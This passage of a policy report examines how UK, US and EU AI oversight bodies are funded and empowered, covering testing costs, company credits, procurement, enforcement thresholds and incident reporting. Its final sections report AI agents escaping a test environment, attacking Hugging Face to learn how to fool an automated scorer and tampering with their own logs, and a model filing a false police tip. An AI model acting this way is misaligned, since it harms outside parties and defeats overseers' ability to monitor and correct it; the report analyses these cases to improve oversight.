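The bill also grows as models improve. If testers double the length of their tasks every five months, to match AISI's latest figures for hacking, and the cost of an attempt grows in proportion, the yearly bill rises from $7.2 million to about $38 million within twelve months. Falling prices will offset some of this increase, but probably not all, because an overseer mostly tests the newest models, which tend to be the most expensive.

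AISI can use the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, funded a twentyfold expansion of the resource, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. These machines let AISI study open-weight models and train models for its own research. AISI can't run Claude or GPT on them unless the developer hands over the weights.

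CAISI has no supercomputer, so it has to rent servers or borrow computing time from other parts of government. The Energy Department's national laboratories own some of the world's fastest machines, and ten of the laboratories joined a testing taskforce that the centre set up in November 2024. Renting is awkward because the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, each either develop frontier models or own a large stake in a company that does.

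### Credits from the companies

An agency that relies on a company's free credits has to ask for more whenever it wants to run more tests. The company can legally refuse, and it learns roughly how much testing the agency plans. Even if the company never refuses, evaluators may hesitate to write a harsh report when they need more credits.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab depends on company credits on a larger scale. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' contributions are cash. The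 lab cannot pay a microbiologist with credits or spend them on a rival's model, so two-thirds of the advertised £300 million will go on its sponsors' own services, which presumably cost the companies less to provide than their list price.

The lab will be an independent non-profit whose first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will not judge AI models. Still, the Cabinet Office is launching it while taking responsibility for AISI, and a minister considering a law to restrain OpenAI and Anthropic would know that a flagship project needed their goodwill. Washington could also disrupt the arrangement, since the lab needs access to these companies' models, which American officials cut off from AISI in September.

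Refusing the offer would also have had drawbacks, because the lab wants the strongest models available and the pledged credits are worth more on paper than AISI's October increase. One reasonable rule would be to accept companies' credits for research that does not evaluate them and pay the normal price for every test that does. On the invented figures above, AISI could afford to follow that rule now, but following it would leave CAISSI with $2.8 million, enough for about 11 of the 38 evaluators it would need.

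### Buying tests and expertise

An agency that is short of staff can get tests from outside suppliers. The US centre did this with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. In October 2026, Scale published the first result, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly.

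More worryingly, models often recognised that a question had a possible dangerous use and answered it anyway. They were also no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. An ordinary test of chemical knowledge would not have revealed these failures, which give developers something specific to fix.

The partnership began in February 2025, and the first test came 20 months later. If a developer replaces its best model every four months, it would have done so five times in that period.

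CAISI and Scale used a cooperative research agreement, under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner. That suits an agency with $10 million, but the partner needs its own reason to do the work. Scale sells testing to governments and companies, and Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that it could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. The centre chose the subject of the test, and Fenkell said that the government must analyse the results and decide what to do about them. But Scale holds the questions, which must stay secret to be useful because models learn tests that circulate widely. In June 2025, four months after the partnership began, Meta, which develops frontier models itself, bought a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale for about $14.3 billion. The questions may therefore be used to test models made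 by a company that owns nearly half of Scale.

The EU AI Office chose an open tender. In summer 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help over three years, split into six lots covering biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation, wider social harms, and software for testing agents. An open tender protects bidders from favouritism and lets smaller firms compete. It is also slow, because the Commission has to compare the bids and check each winner for conflicts of interest, and many of the best evaluation firms already work for developers.

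AISI buys less of its testing than the other two because it can do more itself. DSIT reports in its latest annual accounts that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. It has moved quickly when it needed outsiders. The taskforce that became AISI got its chair, Ian Hogarth, in June 2023, and by early September it had announced partnerships with specialists including the group now called METR and the security firm Trail of Bits. AISI also gives grants, which let researchers choose their own methods. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 a project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so it can fund at least 25 projects.

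Slow purchasing matters more for tests than for most things a government buys. Suppose a tender takes six months and the supplier then needs four months to build a hacking test. On AISI's latest figures, the length of task that models can finish would have doubled twice by then, so a test that was hard enough when the agency wrote the specification would have tasks only a quarter as long as they should be. The agency would do better to buy a supplier's time than a finished product. Under a framework contract, it holds one competition to choose suppliers and agree prices, and for several years afterwards it can place orders within days. The class approval works in a similar way for AISI's hiring.

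### Buying AI as a lever

Governments also buy AI, and they can attach conditions to those purchases without a new law. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget set rules for how federal agencies buy AI, which applied to new tenders from that October. Agencies must avoid terms that tie them to one supplier, and must bar suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial models without explicit consent.

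In December 2025 the office added rules to carry out a presidential order against "woke AI". Agencies must require suppliers to make their large language models truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must also provide basic documents, such as their acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model was built and tested. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their procedures.

Less than eight months passed between the presidential order and that deadline, which is very quick compared with legislation. The rules have little to do with catastrophic risk, but an agency could use the same method to require an independent evaluation before it buys a model. But purchasing rules cover only the products a company wants to sell to the government, so they would miss models that a developer keeps for internal use. They also have less influence when the government is a minor customer. In July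 2025 the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That is a lot of money for a testing institute, but not for companies of that size.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power against Anthropic's safety restrictions. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with suppliers tied to hostile countries. The designation can prevent defence contractors from using a company's products in their Pentagon work.

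The government argued that elected leaders and military commanders, not suppliers, answer for how the country defends itself. The law already limits surveillance and the use of weapons, and if each supplier could add its own limits, officers would have to check a company's terms before acting. The government also argued that Anthropic could influence its models after supplying them. This is a reasonable worry for a military, because a supplier that disagreed with an operation might weaken or withdraw a tool that soldiers relied on.

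Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose targets without a human, and that surveillance law was written before AI could assemble scattered data about millions of people. It also argued that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and that labeling the supplier a security risk punishes it for speaking out.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills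 Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

In its ruling, the appeals court treated a developer's continuing control over its model as a danger, but an overseer usually wants the developer to keep enough control to repair or withdraw a model after release. The case may also make developers more cautious about adding restrictions that a powerful customer dislikes. Anthropic has a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI, so it has been in court against one part of the government while relying on the good faith of another.

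### Charging the industry

Developers could instead pay for oversight through fees fixed in law, which they could not withdraw when they disliked a report. American drug companies have done this since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Until then, taxpayers had paid for drug reviews, and companies complained about long delays. Under the Act, a company pays when it applies for approval, and the fee is the same whether the FDA approves the drug or not. The fee for an application with clinical data was $100,000 in 1993 and about $4.7 million in 2026. Companies also pay a yearly fee for drugs already on the market.

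The FDA can spend the fees it charges drug companies only on reviewing drugs. It can collect them only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a set level, so that the fees add to taxpayer funding instead of replacing it. The agency renegotiates its review deadlines with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the law.

The drug review staff grew from about 1,300 in 1992 to about 2,300 a decade later. Congress's auditors found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months to 14. But the faster approvals could have come from the extra reviewers, the deadlines or the new relationship with the companies that paid.

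Daniel Carpenter, Michael Chernew and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), which relates review times to the number of FDA staff and to who paid for them. More staff meant faster reviews. For a given number of staff, it made little difference whether the money came from fees or taxes. Congress could therefore probably have achieved the same speed by funding the reviewers itself. Staffing, deadlines and management all changed in the same years, so the statistics can't fully separate their effects. The paper also measured the speed of decisions, not their quality. In his later work on safety, Carpenter blames the deadlines that came with the fees more than the fees themselves.

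The main worry about fees is capture. Industry now pays for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and negotiations every five years give companies a say in what the agency promises to do. The money also pulls the agency towards the work companies want. Auditors found that staffing for the FDA's other programmes fell as drug review grew. Defenders reply that reviewers gain nothing by approving a drug, and that an agency without fees depends on politicians who may have no interest in funding it. CAISI's budget is a good example of the second point.

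American savings banks offer a more serious warning about fee-funded regulators. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and a bank could change regulator by changing its type of licence. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for the OTS. Washington Mutual, which the OTS also supervised, supplied up to 15 per cent of the agency's income and collapsed in 2008. A Senate inquiry later criticised the OTS for deferring to the bank's managers, and Congress abolished the agency.

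A frontier AI overseer would have even fewer companies to pay for it. If six developers shared the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed, each would pay about $17 million. They could easily afford it, but if one withdrew from the market or challenged its bill in court, the agency might have to dismiss a sixth of its staff. Funding part of the budget from taxes and letting the agency keep a reserve would make it much less vulnerable to losing one developer's payment.

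The EU charges a similar fee to online platforms, although the AI Act contains none for model developers. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay for their own supervision, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide annual net income. They can't choose a friendlier regulator, because the Commission supervises all of them. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

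## Turning findings into binding decisions

A finding has no binding effect until somebody with authority compares it with a standard and orders the developer to act. The developer also needs a way to contest the order. Only the EU has written all of this into law. Britain relies on persuasion, while the United States has used a law unrelated to testing to stop models.

### Britain: a letter to the Prime Minister

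AISI's warning about AI-driven research shows how quickly a finding can move through British government. Prime Minister Andy Burnham read from de Zoete and Burnikell's letter in Parliament the day after they sent it. He had already questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

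The letter led to no order because ministers had no power to give one. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also proposed four principles: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. Britain will try to turn these into an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

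If AISI found a serious danger in a single model a week before launch, ministers could do little more than telephone the company, warn the public or refuse to buy the product. The law also sets no threshold to compare the result with. The nearest equivalent is a promise 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to define intolerable risks and decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded them. A company that ignores its own threshold breaks no law, and it doesn't need to appeal because it can disagree with AISI and release the model anyway.

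Other British regulators can act against a hospital or bank that uses AI badly, but they mostly have no authority over the developer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a patchy system in which no single body co-ordinates the regulators, and developers can pass liability on to less powerful customers.

### The United States: a testing centre and a separate power to stop

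CAISI is in much the same position as AISI. It shares its results with the developer and the rest of the Commerce Department, but it has no legal threshold to apply and cannot order the developer to make changes.

The federal government can nevertheless stop a model, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie complains that Britain had no say in the decision to cut off foreigners, no recourse and no equivalent power.

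Export control works quickly because the department can impose a licence requirement on a company by letter. But it is a poor tool for safety, since it governs who may receive a technology, not whether the technology is safe enough to use. The department does not have to publish a threshold for acting. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the law companies normally use to challenge an agency in court, so companies are left mainly with constitutional arguments. CAISI could find a serious danger without any order following, and the department could stop a model that CAISI had never tested. Several bills before Congress would connect CAISI's testing to the department's orders.

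### The European Union: Articles 93 and 101

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models released before the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A worrying finding can reach the AI Office through its own evaluation, a developer's documents or the Act's scientific panel, which can send a formal alert. The AI Office examines the finding and the Commission decides. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a developer that refuses can be fined under Article 101.

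The threshold for demanding that a developer reduce a risk is vague. The Commission needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or public safety. No court has yet ruled on how much evidence makes a concern substantiated. Article 93 attaches this condition only to reducing a risk. For withdrawing a model, a much harsher step, it requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", though judges would surely expect strong evidence.

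The developer has several chances to object. The AI Office can open a dialogue before making a request, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Otherwise the developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. The developer then has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

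If the AI Office allows three weeks for a document request, six for an evaluation, four for dialogue, two for the developer's response and two to draft the decision, the process takes 17 weeks. That is about four months, roughly how long a developer takes to replace a model. Real cases will probably take longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. That law lets the Commission impose interim measures in urgent cases, but the AI Act has no explicit equivalent for general-purpose models.

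A fine may not deter a developer that expects large gains from a release. The Commission can impose one only if it shows that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the maximum for a large company is 3 per cent of annual turnover, or about 11 days' sales. The power to withdraw a model is therefore the stronger deterrent, at least for a company that wants to keep selling in Europe.

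By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced any measure under Article 93 or any fine under Article 101. Four months is too short to conclude that it is reluctant to use them.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, examines what Britain lacks. The table lists the ten gaps it identifies beside what EU law offers on each.

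| Gap the committee found in Britain | What EU law provides |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | A computing-power threshold for extra duties, but no fixed level of acceptable risk |
| Statutory powers to get access to models | Articles 91 and 92 |
| Independent verification of safety claims | The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Some duties on risk and security, with disputed reach over internal models |
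| Safety evidence before release | Developers must assess risks and keep documents, but do not need approval |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Article 93 |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Article 93 covers open-weight models, but nobody can recall published weights |
| Liability and redress | New product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software |
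| Protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |

The EU has some answer to every gap, but several are weak, and the weakest concern standards. A government can copy another country's legal power to demand documents, but nobody has written a good definition of acceptable risk for it to copy.

The committee praised AISI's work but said that it is not a regulator. In the committee's view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. For this last reason, the committee counts the missing power to halt deployment as a separate gap. Better access would help AISI find more problems, but the company would still decide what to do about them.

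Byrne's committee wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide which risks are acceptable. It suggested that Britain may need five measures together: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty on developers would need a body to enforce it, but the committee's summary does not name one.

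British workplace law shows how this might work. Employers have a general duty to protect people from harm, so Parliament did not have to define every danger in advance. An inspector who believes that an activity risks serious injury can issue a prohibition notice that stops it at once, without waiting for a minister or a committee. The employer can appeal to a tribunal but must normally obey in the meantime. A similar notice for AI would be legally feasible, but the danger of a model is usually a matter of argument, unlike a missing guard on a machine, which an inspector can see.

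### The government's position

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and ministers were drafting a bill that autumn. A year later they were less keen. When an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that most AI should be regulated where people use it (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Narayan (2026) told Byrne's committee in September that the "full range of potential interventions" was still under consideration. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

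That month ministers also added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly toughens security rules for essential services. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. On 30 November Burnham promised to pass the bill.

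A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a wider AI law, telling the BBC that it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

The fear that regulation would drive AI companies out of Britain is reasonable. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation there. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a company would lose less by leaving it. But the leading developers still sell their main products in the EU, even though the Commission can now fine them.

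Ritchie thinks a regulator with the power to block models, but no duty to do so automatically, would give British ministers something to bargain with. Ritchie concedes that a British ban would not keep out a pandemic virus that a foreign model had helped somebody create. But a regulator could keep out a model that was too easily drawn into sexual conversations with children, whatever other countries did. A national power to block models is therefore most useful against harms to a country's own users, whereas AISI mostly studies other harms.

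### Should the tester also be the regulator?

If Parliament created such a power, it would have to decide who should use it. AISI has the expertise, but the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues against making it a regulator and for making it an independent technical body with its own statute, comparable to the laboratory that maintains Britain's measurement standards. Companies show such a body more than the law requires because it cannot punish them. If AISI could fine them, their lawyers would check every answer, and AISI would learn less.

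Ritchie replies that an institute without powers is like a fire alarm in a building without sprinklers or exits. AISI can warn a developer and the government, but it can't make either act. Ritchie also doubts that companies' goodwill will last. They currently get a useful free service from AISI, but as models become more dangerous they may not want to hear the results. A company that releases a model after AISI warned it about a risk could have that warning used against it in a negligence case.

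Both sides want AISI to remain separate from the regulator, and Ritchie would strictly limit what it can pass on. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, and wants AISI to share relevant information with existing regulators that hold developers to their commitments. The two sides disagree mainly about how urgently Britain needs a new regulator and how much less open companies would be with AISI if it worked alongside one.

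The events of September 2026 weaken the argument from trust, because AISI had a good relationship with Anthropic and no powers over it, yet lost access when the White House asked. They do not show, though, that a regulator would have done better.

Drug regulation suggests that companies will show a regulator a great deal when they need its approval. The FDA both tests the evidence and decides whether to approve a drug, and companies give it the data on every patient because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. The head of the relevant FDA review division can also stop a clinical trial by telephone, but must then explain the reasons in writing within 30 days. The company can answer the objections and ask the agency to reconsider.

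In the EU, scientists at the European Medicines Agency assess a drug, and the Commission then takes the legal decision, nearly always following their advice. Although the scientists only advise, they can protect the public because a drug stays off the market until the Commission approves it. AISI's advice has no such backing, since a developer can release a model without anybody's permission.

Combining the roles also has a drawback. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told the Senate that the officials who approve drugs also decide whether to withdraw them, so withdrawing a drug means admitting their own mistake. Congress's auditors found in 2006 that the FDA's safety office could only advise those officials and had no clear role in their decisions. An agency can therefore have all the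 powers it needs while the staff who find problems can only give advice.

British banking shows what can go wrong when the roles are too far apart. Ritchie is too generous in writing that financial regulators solved the problem of sharing information decades ago. From 1998 the Financial Services Authority supervised banks, while the Bank of England could lend to them in an emergency. When the mortgage lender Northern Rock ran into trouble in 2007, the two bodies and the Treasury co-ordinated badly, and savers queued in the street to withdraw their money. Parliament later returned the supervision of banks' financial safety to the Bank of England. Strict limits on what AISI could tell a regulator would protect companies' candour, but they could also leave the regulator unaware that it had reason to act.

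A compromise would be to fix in advance what AISI must pass on to the regulator. For example, it could report every result above a published level of danger and any serious problem that a developer had refused to fix, and keep the rest confidential. Companies would then know what they could discuss in confidence, and AISI would not have to decide during a dispute whether to break confidentiality.

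### How supervisors watched Silicon Valley Bank fail

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is evidence that giving supervisors legal powers does not ensure that they make decisions. The California bank lent to technology start-ups and held their deposits. Its supervisors at the Federal Reserve could enter the bank, read its records and issue binding orders without having to persuade another agency to act.

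In April 2023, Federal Reserve vice chair Michael Barr published the Fed's own review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, whose assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion. According to the review, supervisors began examining in August 2021 whether the bank could cope with a sudden loss of deposits, and in November they sent it six findings. In May 2022 they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit. In August 2022 they downgraded its management and started to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement step in which a bank agrees to fix specific problems.

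They were still preparing it when the bank closed on 10 March 2023, sixteen months after the letter of November 2021. Depositors had withdrawn more than $40 billion the previous day and were trying to take out about $100 billion more. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times the average for similar banks.

Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had failed to make it fix known problems quickly enough. Staff told reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. Barr linked this to a lighter approach under the previous vice chair, Randal Quarles, who rejected the criticism. An institution reviewing itself has reason to blame a departed official, so this explanation deserves some caution, but the dates and the number of open findings are hard to dispute.

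The findings were also late to address the bank's exposure to rising interest rates, which caused the losses that destroyed it. Many concerned governance, and supervisors did not issue a formal finding on the exposure until November 2022. A faster response to the earlier findings might have made the bank safer without removing that exposure.

The bank had set its own limit on how much rising interest rates could cost it, and in 2022 its models showed that it was over the limit. That April it changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the risk its models reported but not the actual risk. This is a strong objection to relying on AI developers' own thresholds, as the Seoul commitments do, because the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test and can revise either when the result is inconvenient.

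### Rules that force a decision

American law has a rule to stop bank supervisors from hesitating, but it did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank. In the 1980s, supervisors often let failing savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", which requires the regulator to act when a bank's capital, the money its owners stand to lose, falls below set levels.

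| Main trigger | What has to follow |
|---|---|
| Total capital below 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets | The bank submits a plan to rebuild its capital, normally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Total capital below 6 per cent of risk-weighted assets | The regulator takes stronger measures, such as requiring the bank to raise capital or merge |
| Tangible equity at or below 2 per cent of total assets | The regulator normally closes or takes control of the bank within 90 days |

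Risk-weighted assets give safe loans less weight than risky ones. The rules include other ratios, and a bank that falls below the threshold for any one of them drops into the lower category.

The triggers spare officials the hardest choice, whether to close a bank that might have survived, and banks know in advance what will happen to them. But Silicon Valley Bank's capital was comfortably above every trigger level until its last week. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts. The rules did not count that loss, which was almost as large as the bank's total equity of about $16 billion. The Government Accountability Office had warned in 2011 that capital tends to fall only after a bank is in serious trouble, and recommended adding earlier triggers.

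### Is there a measure for AI that could do this?

A good trigger for regulatory action must rely on a measure that changes before the harm occurs and that the company cannot alter by adopting a new assumption. It must also be precise enough to survive a challenge in court.

The computing power used in training is the easiest to measure. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. This threshold is a sensible way to decide which models deserve attention, but it would be a very poor reason to stop one, because it doesn't measure a model's safeguards and better methods let developers train stronger models with less computing power.

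Test scores measure danger more directly but less reliably. Suppose a law required safeguards for any model that completed at least half of 40 hacking tasks. A model whose true success rate was 45 per cent would still complete 20 tasks nearly a third of the time by luck, and one whose true rate was 55 per cent would fall short about a fifth of the time. With 400 tasks, both errors would drop to between 2 and 3 per cent. But building 400 hard tasks is expensive, the tasks would soon become too easy for newer models, and the calculation assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A developer could also train its model to score just below the threshold.

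Another problem with measuring the length of task that a model can finish alone, as AISI does, is that testers sometimes cannot find the upper limit. The time needed to break a model's safeguards depends on which experts try. None of these measures is as settled as bank capital, which rests on audited accounts and decades of argument about definitions but still did not reflect the loss that mattered.

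Attaching triggers to events that nobody can dispute would be more realistic. A law could require a developer to give the overseer access to a model a set number of weeks before releasing it. American drug law has a similar rule. A company that wants to begin testing a new drug on people must submit its plans and wait 30 days, and can then start unless the FDA objects. The rule applies without anyone having to measure how dangerous the drug is.

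The same approach could apply to findings that a company has not addressed. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, can make recommendations to regulators, who must follow them or publicly explain why they have not. If AISI could do the same, a minister who received a serious finding would have, say, 30 days to act or tell Parliament why not. A 90-day version of the rule would have forced the Federal Reserve to decide whether to act on the November 2021 findings about Silicon Valley Bank by the end of January 2022, more than 13 months before the bank failed.

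Such a deadline would also tempt some evaluators to grade a finding as moderate rather than serious, to avoid triggering the deadline and a public argument, particularly if they were unsure or expected to need the company's help soon. The overseer would need a second team to check the grades, and it would have to publish how many findings received each grade.

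## Receiving incident reports and responding

A deadline for acting on a finding helps only if the overseer receives the finding. When a model causes harm, the developer or the victim usually knows first, and the government finds out only if one of them reports it.

To handle incident reports, a state needs a law that specifies who must report and which events count. It needs an office that takes reports at any hour, with staff who can tell which are urgent. It also needs investigators who can read the records of what a model did, and an authority that can get the developer, the victim and the police working from the same facts. Other developers may well repeat the mistake unless somebody publishes what went wrong.

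Keeping two analysts on duty around the clock takes about 11 employees. Each post must be staffed for 8,736 hours a year, and someone who works 37 hours a week for 44 weeks provides 1,628. AISI could find that many people among its 100 or so technical staff. At CAISSI, whose budget might pay for 40 people, 11 analysts would be more than a quarter of the agency.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

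In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, with the usual safeguards off. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. The dates below come from CyberScoop, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

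| Date in 2026 | What happened | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents, and OpenAI let the run continue | Internal alert |
| 4 July | OpenAI took a failed internal service offline; it resumed testing on 7 July | Breakdown of the service |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaked without OpenAI noticing | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent and said it had told law enforcement | Public notice and police report |
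| 16 or 17 July (accounts differ) | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Customer enquiry |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI traced a new alert to its own agents | Internal alert, then contact with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI's announcement |

The two companies discovered almost by accident that they were dealing with the same incident, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI.

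A national reporting office would probably have saved only a day or two at that stage, since OpenAI had nothing to report until its alert of 19 July. The office could have helped much more in June, but OpenAI let the run continue after that month's alert and so would hardly have volunteered a report. An official would have learned of the June alert only if the law had required companies to report warning signs as well as damage.

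In the investigation that followed, Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved attack code. The team had to use an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A state forensic team would want to arrange access to models without such filters before an emergency.

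OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine events between 7 and 13 July, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Their 91-page analysis found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many people had believed the aim was to steal the test answers, but the agents could already produce answers by cheating. The agents had also tampered with records of their own actions. Investigators of such an incident therefore need logs that the agents cannot reach, and a government could require such logs as a condition of testing.

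OpenAI chose the investigators and the dates they could examine, and Forlini notes that the company did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Members of Congress received little more information. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing on 31 July. When another group of members wrote to OpenAI in August, the company referred them to material it had already published, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office.

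### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's instructions prohibited it from logging in, entering personal data or making purchases, but not from submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

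Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. It published an account on 9 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then searched their records and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

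A strict reporting deadline would have shortened that delay by about a week. The rest came from Anthropic not knowing what its model had done. If the form had reached a detective in July, investigators might have looked for a witness who did not exist, and nobody could have warned them.

Anthropic decided for itself whom to tell. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company briefed the White House on the cases that involved American government websites and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations publicly, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether every affected organisation was notified.

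Publishing one incident can lead to the discovery of others. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching for hacking tests that had reached the real internet. The earliest break-in it found dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to Rep. Casar's office. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organisations Anthropic then contacted had apparently not noticed the break-ins.

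### What the law requires

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
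| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet law | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers | 24 hours |

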